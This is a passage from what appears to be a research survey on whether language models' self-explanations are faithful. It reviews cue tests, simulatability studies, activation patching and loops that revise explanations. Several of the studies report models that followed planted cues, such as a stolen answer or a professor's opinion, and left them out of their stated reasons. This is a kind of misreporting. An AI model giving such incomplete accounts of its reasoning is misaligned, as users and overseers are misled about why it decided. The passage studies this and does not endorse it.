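
The models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases overall. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged using a stolen answer more often than deferring to a professor. This may be partly because the prompt with the stolen answer explicitly told the model to use it.

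The rates depend on how acknowledgements are judged. When Young searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, the overall rate was 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 98.9%, compared with 68.3% when Claude was the judge. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% was also higher than the 39% that Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025, perhaps because Young's cues were more explicit. Young ran each question only once without a cue, so some of the answers could have switched even without one.

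A cruder keyword count found the cue acknowledged in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing cues they had recognised, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, and the count does not measure whether models omit cues more often than other steps. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the cue.

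### Asking for the reason afterwards

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* is a closer comparison because it asked models to explain their answers afterward, just as a critique comes after the grade. It inserted a hint into the models' reasoning and later asked why an item was missing from a list. The hint reduced how often the three models named the expected item from over 99% of responses to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the hint.

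The two kinds of hint gave different reasons for leaving Einstein off a list of scientists. One was hatred of humans, and the other was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The table shows how often the models disclosed the inserted reason.

| Model | Hostile reason | Reasonable-sounding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

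All three models disclosed the reasonable-sounding reason far more often than the hostile one, so an inability to report what was in their reasoning can't fully explain the low rates for the hostile one. The models may have avoided repeating something offensive. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. With the reasonable-sounding hint, it still named the item in 44% of its responses, and the researchers seem to have asked why the item was missing even in those cases, when it had no omission to explain.

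### Leaving out a cause and mentioning everything

What an explanation says may be true even if it omits the cue. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that cue tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They sampled 128 responses to each question from three small models. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference when the cue was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer.

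Gemma could reach its figure even if most of its explanations left out the cue. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. The model can evidently mention the professor, but someone who reads a single explanation will usually not see this. Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires an explanation to include all the important causes, so one that leaves out a cue that reversed the answer is unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true.

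A model could also pass a cue test by repeating its whole prompt. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore tested whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and measured how far each insertion shifted the model's probabilities. If P is the probability of each possible answer before the insertion and Q is its probability afterwards, then:

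shift = ½ × the sum of |P − Q| over all answers

In one example, Llama 2 70B classified the statement that some horses were scrawny as "neutral" in relation to a description of four horses pulling a carriage. When the researchers described the horses as joyous, the model changed its answer to "contradiction", a shift of 0.70. Its explanation, that joyous horses are not scrawny, mentioned the word that had changed its answer.

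Across many insertions, Siegel and colleagues calculated the correlation between the size of the shift each inserted word caused and whether the explanation mentioned that word. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations omitted an influential word 24% of the time, the model's lowest rate on the three task sets. But the correlation was only 0.08, because the explanations were wordy and repeated much of the question whether or not the words mattered. When the model judged pairs of sentences, its explanations omitted influential words 29% of the time, but the correlation was 0.41.

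The same problem would arise if a judge complained about evidence, structure, length and tone in every critique. The critiques would often include the real reason for the grade, but the student couldn't tell which complaint it was.

Planted cues are also artificial. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that already sway a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning, and gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. A planted cue also can't test an explanation if the model ignores the cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives this as a reason to look for other tests as models improve. In Young's study, cues still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

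### Predicting the model's other decisions

If a critique correctly identifies what a judge cares about, reading it should help someone predict the judge's grades for similar essays. Simulatability is how much an explanation improves such predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the best evidence so far that self-explanations carry information about the model that wrote them.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, the model had to decide whether a patient had heart disease. The second case in a pair generally differed from the first in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol. The model decided the first case and explained its decision. Five predictor models then guessed the model's decision on the second case, once with the explanation and once without it.

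The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalised gain would be 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion with other predictors, prompts and baselines, but average gains varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

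Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family | Gain with self-explanations | Gain with other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
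| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, and the differences were statistically significant, but other models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. A competent outsider who saw the case and the answer could supply most of the information that helped the predictors.

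The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to privileged access, meaning information about a model that is available to the model but not to an outside observer. An interpretation that assumes less is that the explanations and decisions both come from what the model learned about heart disease in general. A model that learned to treat age as very important in heart disease will tend to mention age in its explanations and use it in its decisions, even if it has no access to how it reached a particular decision. Its explanation would then be informative about the model, and probably often correct, but it would not be a record of the decision. The models also explained before answering in some cases and after answering in others, so some of the explanations could have shaped the answers.

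Some explanations made predictions worse. In a detailed breakdown of ten models, between 5.8% and 15.1% of each model's explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

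Some predictions failed because the models' answers vary randomly. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalised gain of only 77.8%. But the model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so they must also have left out or misstated a good deal.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied how the result depends on the way researchers change the question. They used yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their changes drew on pragmatics, the study of how context and unstated assumptions affect meaning. They replaced a key word with a related one, changed "all" to "some", added background facts, or challenged an assumption behind the question.

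Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker judge's accuracy at predicting the model's answers by about 32 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 16. Chains of thought helped almost as much. Human participants also predicted the model's answers better with explanations. The kind of change that best revealed this benefit differed between the two judges, so a study that used only one kind could give a misleading estimate.

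These gains are much larger than the 3.8 to 10.8 points in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but the two are hard to compare. On the questions with added facts, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is below chance. The judge could decline to guess, which probably lowered its accuracy, so some of the gain may come from explanations making it more willing to answer. Hong and Roth's main comparison was also between an explanation and none, so it does not show how much of the gain depended on the explanation being the model's own.

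### Unexpected behaviour and tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues produced their explanation of Gemma's coding error with an automated system called CHIVE. It works in four steps:

1. The system collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour.
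3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments. Each time, it collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The investigator traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator replaced "I'm hooked on" with "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

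Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a specific edit would change a specific behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. Renaming the parameters in Gemma's case cut the error's frequency by 83 points, so the claim about those names counted as true.

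They then tested whether tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, would help another model judge these claims. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and could consult one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone, for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

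The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. The descriptions written by one of the tools explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. The predictor could not edit the prompt or change the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore a reason for caution in using these tools to check a critique, but it does not rule out other ways of examining a model's internals.

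Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Both models also got better at judging whether removing a planted cue would change their answer, although their training had not targeted that task.

On investigations outside their training data, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which received only the conversation. To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on data about itself and the other model. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.

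This result does not contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which examined larger models without special training and found only a small advantage for self-explanations. The experiment with two 8-billion-parameter models suggests that a model can learn to predict itself from evidence that an outsider could use equally well. Better self-prediction also did not reliably produce better explanations. Open-ended explanations from models trained to write them helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many of the explanations' confident, specific claims were wrong.

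### Intervening inside the model

A model that never mentions a cue might still use information about it while writing the explanation, and the text alone cannot show whether it does. Researchers can test for this with activation patching. They run the model on two versions of a prompt, such as one with a cue naming answer B and one with a cue naming answer C. They then copy some activations from the second run into the first and make no other changes. If the output moves towards what the model would have written with the second cue, the copied activations may contain information about the cue that the model uses.

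Inserting activations from any other run can disturb the output. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) set out to separate this disturbance from the effect of the cue, a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Across 2,116 questions, the cue made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer, and a fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, about 30 points more likely.

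Each model then had to explain why it had chosen the wrong answer. For three of the four models, at most 1.8% of the explanations credited the expert. For Qwen3-8B, the figure was 6.4%, and it mentioned the expert mostly on questions where it had not followed the cue. The experiment assigned it the wrong answer on those questions too, so it had to explain a choice it had not made.

In the patching experiment, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's prediction of the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the study's scale, while activations from a run with a different cue shifted it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which answer the cue attributed to the expert.

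Another experiment fitted a direction, a pattern of change across many activations, to track which answer the cue named. The strongest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction captured the differences between cues well on questions outside the fitting data (R² of 0.95). Erasing it moved the model's next-word prediction 0.28% as far as changing the cue did. This effect was tiny but statistically clear, and it was larger than the effect of a random direction with similar geometry.

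Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions in the same way after scrambling the labels that recorded which answer each cue had named. These directions should have contained no systematic information about the cue, but they reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect could therefore have come from the fitting procedure. Using only the random direction as a control would not have revealed this.

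Llama-3.2-1B passed one version of the test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activations along the fitted direction with its value under the other cue. The effect exceeded both controls by the required margin, but it was about 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue. The edit was also roughly three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random control's, so its size might explain the result. The model did not pass when Eftekharizadeh erased the direction instead.

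Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations' access to the cue is "not established", but the experiments don't rule it out. The interventions edited only one position in the text or moved whole components between runs. In the experiments with directions, the cue's words also stayed in the prompt, so the model could have read them by another route. Switching the expert's choice changed both which answer the cue named and whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so even a clear effect would have been ambiguous.

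### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests based on a model's outputs measure self-consistency, meaning whether its answers and explanations fit together. A faithful explanation should pass such a test, but passing doesn't establish faithfulness, since the answer and a matching explanation may come from different processes. They also point out that a model may not recognise a cue that influences it, so its explanation shouldn't be expected to mention that cue.

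Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, hides parts of the input to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two sets of estimates. If the line about ten minutes contributed heavily to the essay's grade but hardly at all to the critique, the estimates would differ. They still call this a measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's workings. CC-SHAP also doesn't check what the explanation claims, and the line could influence the wording of a critique that mentions only problems with the evidence.

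Siegel and colleagues reply that changing an input and seeing the answer change does reveal something about the real process, because it shows that the answer depends on that input. The researcher can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test, because an earlier method for finding what a model "knows" in its activations often picked up unrelated features. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels are another example of a misleading internal result.

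The reply is convincing about what caused the answer, but it does not establish how the model arrived at the explanation. Even if a judge's critiques mentioned the line about ten minutes only when it had lowered the grade, the judge might have inferred from its own prompt that such a line would count against the essay, as another model could. But Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires an explanation to represent the decision accurately, and does not specify how the model must know. A school checking whether such lines affect grades could therefore use the judge's inferences, as long as it had evidence that they were usually right.

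### When tests disagree

The same explanation can pass one faithfulness test and fail another. Parcalabescu and Frank found that existing tests gave varying results on the same models and data, and Dhaini and colleagues' two measures disagreed on about half of explanations. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the cue test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the chain of thought had influenced it even though it left out the cue.

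Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disagreements often arise because the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete. They analysed eight criteria for explanations that select or rank parts of an input. Each criterion involves a choice of which altered inputs to compare with the original, what the model should do on them if the explanation is right, and how to combine the results. Two of the criteria are:

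comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score without the selected parts

sufficiency = score on the full input − score on the selected parts alone

A high comprehensiveness value is better, because removing the selected parts weakened the model's support for its answer. For sufficiency, a low value is better, because the selected parts were enough to maintain that support. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

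Their analysis does not cover free-text explanations, but a similar conflict can arise with critiques. Suppose a judge fails any essay that lacks evidence or ends abruptly. It fails an essay with both faults and explains that the essay lacks evidence. If the student adds evidence, the essay still fails, which suggests that the stated reason made no difference. But if a researcher removes only the evidence from a good essay, that essay fails too, which suggests that the reason was enough. A student who wants to pass needs to know the first result, while a school checking whether the judge takes evidence into account needs the second.

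Shanklin and colleagues want researchers to justify a test of faithfulness by what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice in which a United States lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. These notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants understand where they fell short. The law requires accurate reasons but lets lenders decide how to select them, so it settles only some of the choices in a test of faithfulness.

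### Adding these tests to a rewriting experiment

A planted cue is the easiest addition. The researcher would have the judge grade a few hundred essays, each several times with the line about ten minutes and several times without it. The judge would then write a critique explaining a grade it gave with the line present, and people who did not know the grades would record whether the critique mentioned the line. The critique would go into the rewriting prompt as usual, and the researcher would still run the retry and placebo conditions.

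The researcher must remove the line from both the original and the rewrite before a separate judge grades them. Otherwise, the rewrite could get a higher grade only because it lacks the line. The researcher would then know, for each critique, whether it reported a known influence on s0 and whether it led to a better y1.

Siegel and colleagues' correction applies here too. Some essays will get the same grade with and without the line, and critiques of those essays should mention it less often. If the judge mentions the line equally often whether or not it changed the grade, its mentions don't show what drove the grade. An omission proves only that the critique left out one cause, and the essay's lack of evidence might also have lowered the grade.

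A simulatability test can check the stated reason more directly. The researcher would prepare several altered versions of each draft, some with added evidence but the same length and others with added length but no new evidence, and have the judge grade each in a separate conversation. Predictors would see the original draft and its grade, then guess the other grades under three conditions: with no critique, with the judge's critique, and with a critique by another model that had given the draft the same grade. The third condition is important because explanations from other models produced most of the gain in prediction accuracy in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

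The researcher could then compare, across the essays, how much each critique helped the predictors with how much it helped the rewrite. If the critiques that produced the best rewrites helped no more than the others in predicting the judge, a better rewrite would be a poor sign of faithfulness. The predictors should not see the rewrites' grades, because these would give them extra information about the judge.

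Activation patching would be harder to add because it requires access to the judge's internals and a known cause to trace. The line about ten minutes could serve as that cause. The researcher could copy activations from a grading run into the run that produced the critique, once from a grading run with the line and once from one with a neutral line of the same length. If the two patches affected the critique differently, that would be evidence that information about the line had reached it, provided that both patches changed the activations by the same amount. If their effects did not differ, the researcher could conclude only that this intervention had not revealed a route from the line to the critique.

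## Refining the explanation itself

In most of the loops so far, the model wrote its explanation once and then rewrote an essay, a program or an answer. Some researchers instead keep the answer fixed, have a model rewrite the explanation, and use a faithfulness test as the second evaluation. The second score then at least comes from a test of faithfulness, but a rewritten explanation can score higher without being a more accurate report, just as a longer essay can get a better grade without being better.

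### Revising an explanation with feedback

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) introduced SR-NLE, a loop that resembles Self-Refine and uses one model throughout.

1. The model answers a question.
2. It sees the question and its answer, and explains the answer in about two short sentences.
3. It receives feedback on the explanation.
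4. It rewrites the explanation with the feedback in the prompt. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to three rounds, while the answer stays the same.

The model gets one of two kinds of feedback. One is its own critique, written after the model is asked whether the explanation reflects its actual reasoning and what is missing. The other is a list of the five words in the question that mattered most to its answer.

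Wang and Atanasova produced these lists in three ways. They asked the model to rate the words itself, and they used two attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. One uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next. The other, integrated gradients, measures how sensitive the answer is to each word as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text.

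To test the explanations, they added a random adjective or adverb to each question and looked for cases in which the model's answer changed. An explanation of the new answer failed if it did not contain the added word:

unfaithfulness rate = explanations that omit the added word / additions that changed the answer

They tried 20 additions on each of 3,000 questions. The questions came from ECQA, e-SNLI and ComVE, 1,000 from each. ComVE asks which of two sentences defies common sense. The four models (Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first explanations had an average unfaithfulness rate of 54.81%. The table shows the average after revision.

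| Feedback | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | 50.64% | 47.58% |
| Words the model rated as important | 39.01% | 37.23% |
| Words chosen by integrated gradients | 38.80% | 36.30% |
| Words chosen by attention | 38.48% | 36.02% |

Lists based on attention did best, but all three kinds of list gave similar results. Wang and Atanasova also sampled 20 new explanations for each answer and kept the most typical one, which is roughly equivalent to a retry control. This lowered the rate to 49.74% without any feedback. The written critiques beat this by only about 2 points, whereas the lists beat it by 12 to 14.

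### Truer explanations or more words

A word list gives the model much of what the test checks for, which is whether the revised explanation contains the added word. Because that word changed the answer, a good attribution method should rank it highly and put it on the list. The prompt then tells the model to revise an explanation that leaves out the listed words.

If the list is right, the new explanation mentions something that influenced the answer. But the test checks only whether the word appears, so an explanation could say the word made no difference and still pass.

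Even a list of random words could improve the score. Suppose a question has 20 words, and the model receives five of them chosen at random. The list will include the added word a quarter of the time. If the model works all five words into its explanation and removes nothing, a quarter of the failing explanations will pass. The unfaithfulness rate would fall from 54.8% to about 41%, which is almost three-quarters of the improvement that the attention lists achieved.

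The true figure depends on the length of the questions and on how many of the listed words the model uses. Wang and Atanasova did not test random lists, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from choosing the right words. In the iFlip experiments on editing texts, random words sometimes worked better than important ones.

Longer explanations also have more chances to include the added word. The researchers prompted the model to keep its revisions about as long as the original, but they grew longer with each round as the unfaithfulness rate fell. Length can't fully explain the drop, because written critiques led to the longest explanations and the smallest gains. The rate also fell as the researchers lengthened the list from one word to nine. This could be because the extra words were important, or simply because the model had more words to mention.

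*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar problem in some tests of attribution methods. These tests keep some words of an input and drop others, and a method can inflate its score by keeping more. The paper proposes comparing methods at the same expected rate of keeping words. For SR-NLE, the equivalent would be a strict word limit on every explanation, including the first.

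SR-NLE's test ignores added words that leave the answer unchanged, which made up between 85% and 98% of additions, depending on the model and the dataset. Another check would be whether the revised explanations mention these words more often too. If they do, the explanations have become less selective, which Siegel and colleagues' correlation between a word's influence and its mention would detect.

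### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, use a test that does not depend on finding a particular word. They put a contradiction of the explanation into the prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. If f(x) is the answer to question x, and ¬e is a statement that means the opposite of explanation e, then:

contrary-hint score = 1 if f(x, ¬e) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise

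Suppose a model answers that people keep milk in the fridge and explains that cold slows spoiling. A researcher asks again, adding that cold makes milk spoil faster. If the model now chooses the cupboard, the explanation scores 1.

Chuang and colleagues argue theoretically that the score is a "sound and discriminative" estimator of faithfulness. For a guarantee like this to apply to a real model, a contradiction must change the model's answer if and only if it denies a reason the model used. The contradiction must also deny the explanation without introducing anything else that could sway the model.

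Real models can violate these assumptions. If either of two faults is enough to fail an essay, denying one of them may not change the decision, so a true reason can score 0. A false reason can score 1 if the model treats whatever the prompt contains as true, a weakness that Dhaini and colleagues' edit test shares. For example, a judge that failed the essay for its length but gave weak evidence as the reason might still pass it when the prompt states that the evidence is excellent.

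In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé take a related approach. They measure how strongly an explanation supports or opposes the model's prediction, and they describe this consistency as one aspect of faithfulness.

An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), describes two loops meant to raise the contrary-hint score. In each of the first loop's 20 rounds, a language model reads its earlier explanations and their scores, then writes a new explanation. The second loop improves the prompt used to generate explanations. In each of its 50 rounds, the model tries a prompt on 15 training questions, averages the scores and uses the record of earlier prompts and their averages to write a better prompt.

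Both loops raised the score on commonsense, reading comprehension, and cause-and-effect questions. But with 20 rounds in the first loop, some explanations could have passed because of lucky wording in the contradiction. Rescoring each final explanation with several new contradictions would show how often this happened.

The second loop was tested better, on new questions that included some from related datasets. The optimised prompts scored higher than the original ones there, so they had not merely adapted to the training questions. They could still have adapted to the score itself, for example by eliciting explanations whose contradictions reveal a different answer.

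The researchers also used two classifiers to check whether the contradictions were real opposites, and these classified up to 86% of them as opposites on one dataset and up to 82% on another. The optimised explanations also resembled human-written ones more often than the baseline explanations did, which is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. A more direct control would be to contradict reasons known to have had no influence on the answer. If the answer changed about as often, a high score would mostly reflect how readily the model changes its answer when any reason is contradicted.

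### Training on constructed explanations

A model can also learn to write explanations that pass a test, without needing feedback each time. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, first had to construct explanations to train on, since nobody has a supply of explanations known to be faithful. They removed each word of a text in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell:

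influence of a word = probability of the answer with the word − probability without it

They then used the most influential word to build explanations in three styles. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", which the model classified as negative, the explanation could name the word "hate", blank it out, or replace it with "love" to reverse the answer. An explanation passes the test if removing or replacing the word changes the model's answer in a new conversation.

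The researchers trained Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on tweets, pairs of sentences and news stories. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations of tweets passed. For comparison, they trained one model on the correct classifications instead of explanations.

| Style | Before training | Trained on correct classifications | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
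| Naming the word | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Blanking out the word | 11.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Replacing the word | 30.3% | 27.0% | 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 settings, which covered both models, all three tasks and all three styles. These gains can't come from longer explanations, because Doi and colleagues counted only explanations that used exactly one word. When they later allowed any number of words, they compared explanations of equal length, from one word to five. Only the models trained to name words did consistently better at every length.

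A model trained only to name influential words in tweets also got better at the other two styles of explanation, blanking those words out and replacing them. The gains carried over less well to new tasks. Training it to name words in tweets raised the score by 7.2 points on pairs of sentences and 4.4 points on news stories, but training on the other two styles did not reliably help.

Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had only learned tricks that suit the test. They found that the model's successful explanations used different words in different settings, such as "hate" and "can't" for tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. This rules out a fixed list of favourite words, but it doesn't show that the model was reporting on itself, because almost anyone could guess that "hate" makes a tweet negative. Training one model on another model's influential words would be a useful control.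 Karvonen and colleagues found that two models learned to predict each other as well as themselves, which suggests that this training might work about as well as training a model on its own influential words.

The training also changed how the models classified texts. After the 13-billion-parameter model learned to name influential words in news stories, its accuracy at classifying them fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. If its answers also became less stable, removing almost any word might change them, which would raise the score even if the explanations were no better. This is less of a worry for tweets, where accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%. Measuring how often removing a random word changes the answer, before and after training, would show how much of the gain came from less stable answers.

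### Using a different kind of test

Doi and colleagues test all three styles in much the same way, by editing a word and checking whether the answer changes. The training examples came from a similar procedure, so success in a new style is weaker evidence than success on a different kind of test, such as simulatability. Wang and Atanasova also used only one kind of test, and they suggest adding simulatability.

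Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) used three tests in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, although their method changes the answer to fit the explanation. They call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. Their method addresses incompleteness. Suppose a model chooses between two candidates for a nursing job, and its explanation does not mention gender. A second model removes gender from the candidates' descriptions, and the first model decides again in a new conversation.

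One experiment used questions with a planted hint. The table shows the scores with and without the method. The best possible score on each test is 1.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B, before | Qwen3.5-9B, after | Gemma 4 12B, before | Gemma 4 12B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint when it changed the answer | 0.225 | 1.000 | 0.120 | 1.000 |
| Correlation between influence and mention | 0.274 | 0.873 | 0.335 | 0.924 |
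| Normalised gain in simulatability | −0.083 | 0.211 | −0.190 | 0.125 |

The method deletes every hint that the explanation does not mention, so the perfect scores in the first row are not evidence that it works. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are perfect "by construction". Deletion also helps with the second test, since a deleted hint has no influence and gets no mention. The third test is the most independent of the method. Its gains are smaller and less certain, with 95% intervals for the final scores of 0 to 0.47 for Qwen and 0 to 0.33 for Gemma.

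This method would give the student a new grade with a more complete explanation, but it would not explain the original 5. It would also be hard to apply if the judge had responded to the essay's length, because length can't be deleted the way a hint can.

Two faithfulness tests can give conflicting results even when no one has optimised for either, as Zaman and Srivastava found with chains of thought. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which tests to trust. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes measuring how often a test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. It would make sense to repeat this check after a loop has optimised explanations for the test, because a test that works on ordinary explanations may fail on those written to pass it.

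A researcher could test SR-NLE by comparing three sets of revised explanations under the same word limit: one revised using important words as feedback, one using random words from the same question, and one with no feedback. Another model would then use each set to predict the original model's answers to altered questions. If important words improved these predictions more than random words did, the revised explanations would probably describe the model more accurately. If they improved only the score for mentioning the added word, the revision loop would probably have over-optimised for that test.

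### Whether the explanation is still the model's own

When an attribution method selects the words, the revised explanation depends partly on a measurement that the model did not make. An SR-NLE explanation based on attention weights may therefore be faithful without being evidence that the model can report its own reasons. The explanations in FaithLM's experiments were not self-explanations, because GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 wrote them for answers by Vicuna-7B or Phi-2.

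The version of SR-NLE in which the model rates the words itself is more plausibly the model's own account than the versions that use attribution methods, and it did almost as well. Wang and Atanasova take this as a sign that models can identify what mattered to their answers. But a random adjective may stand out to any reader, so another model might have picked the same words. Giving a different model the question and answer and asking it to choose the words would test this.

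Someone who only wants to know what influenced an answer may not care where the words came from, and might do better to read the word list directly. The rewritten explanation adds a claim about how the words mattered, and neither the attribution method nor the search for the added word checks that claim. If "evidence" is on the list for the student's essay, the model could write that the essay has too little evidence or that its evidence is unconvincing, and the list would support both equally well.
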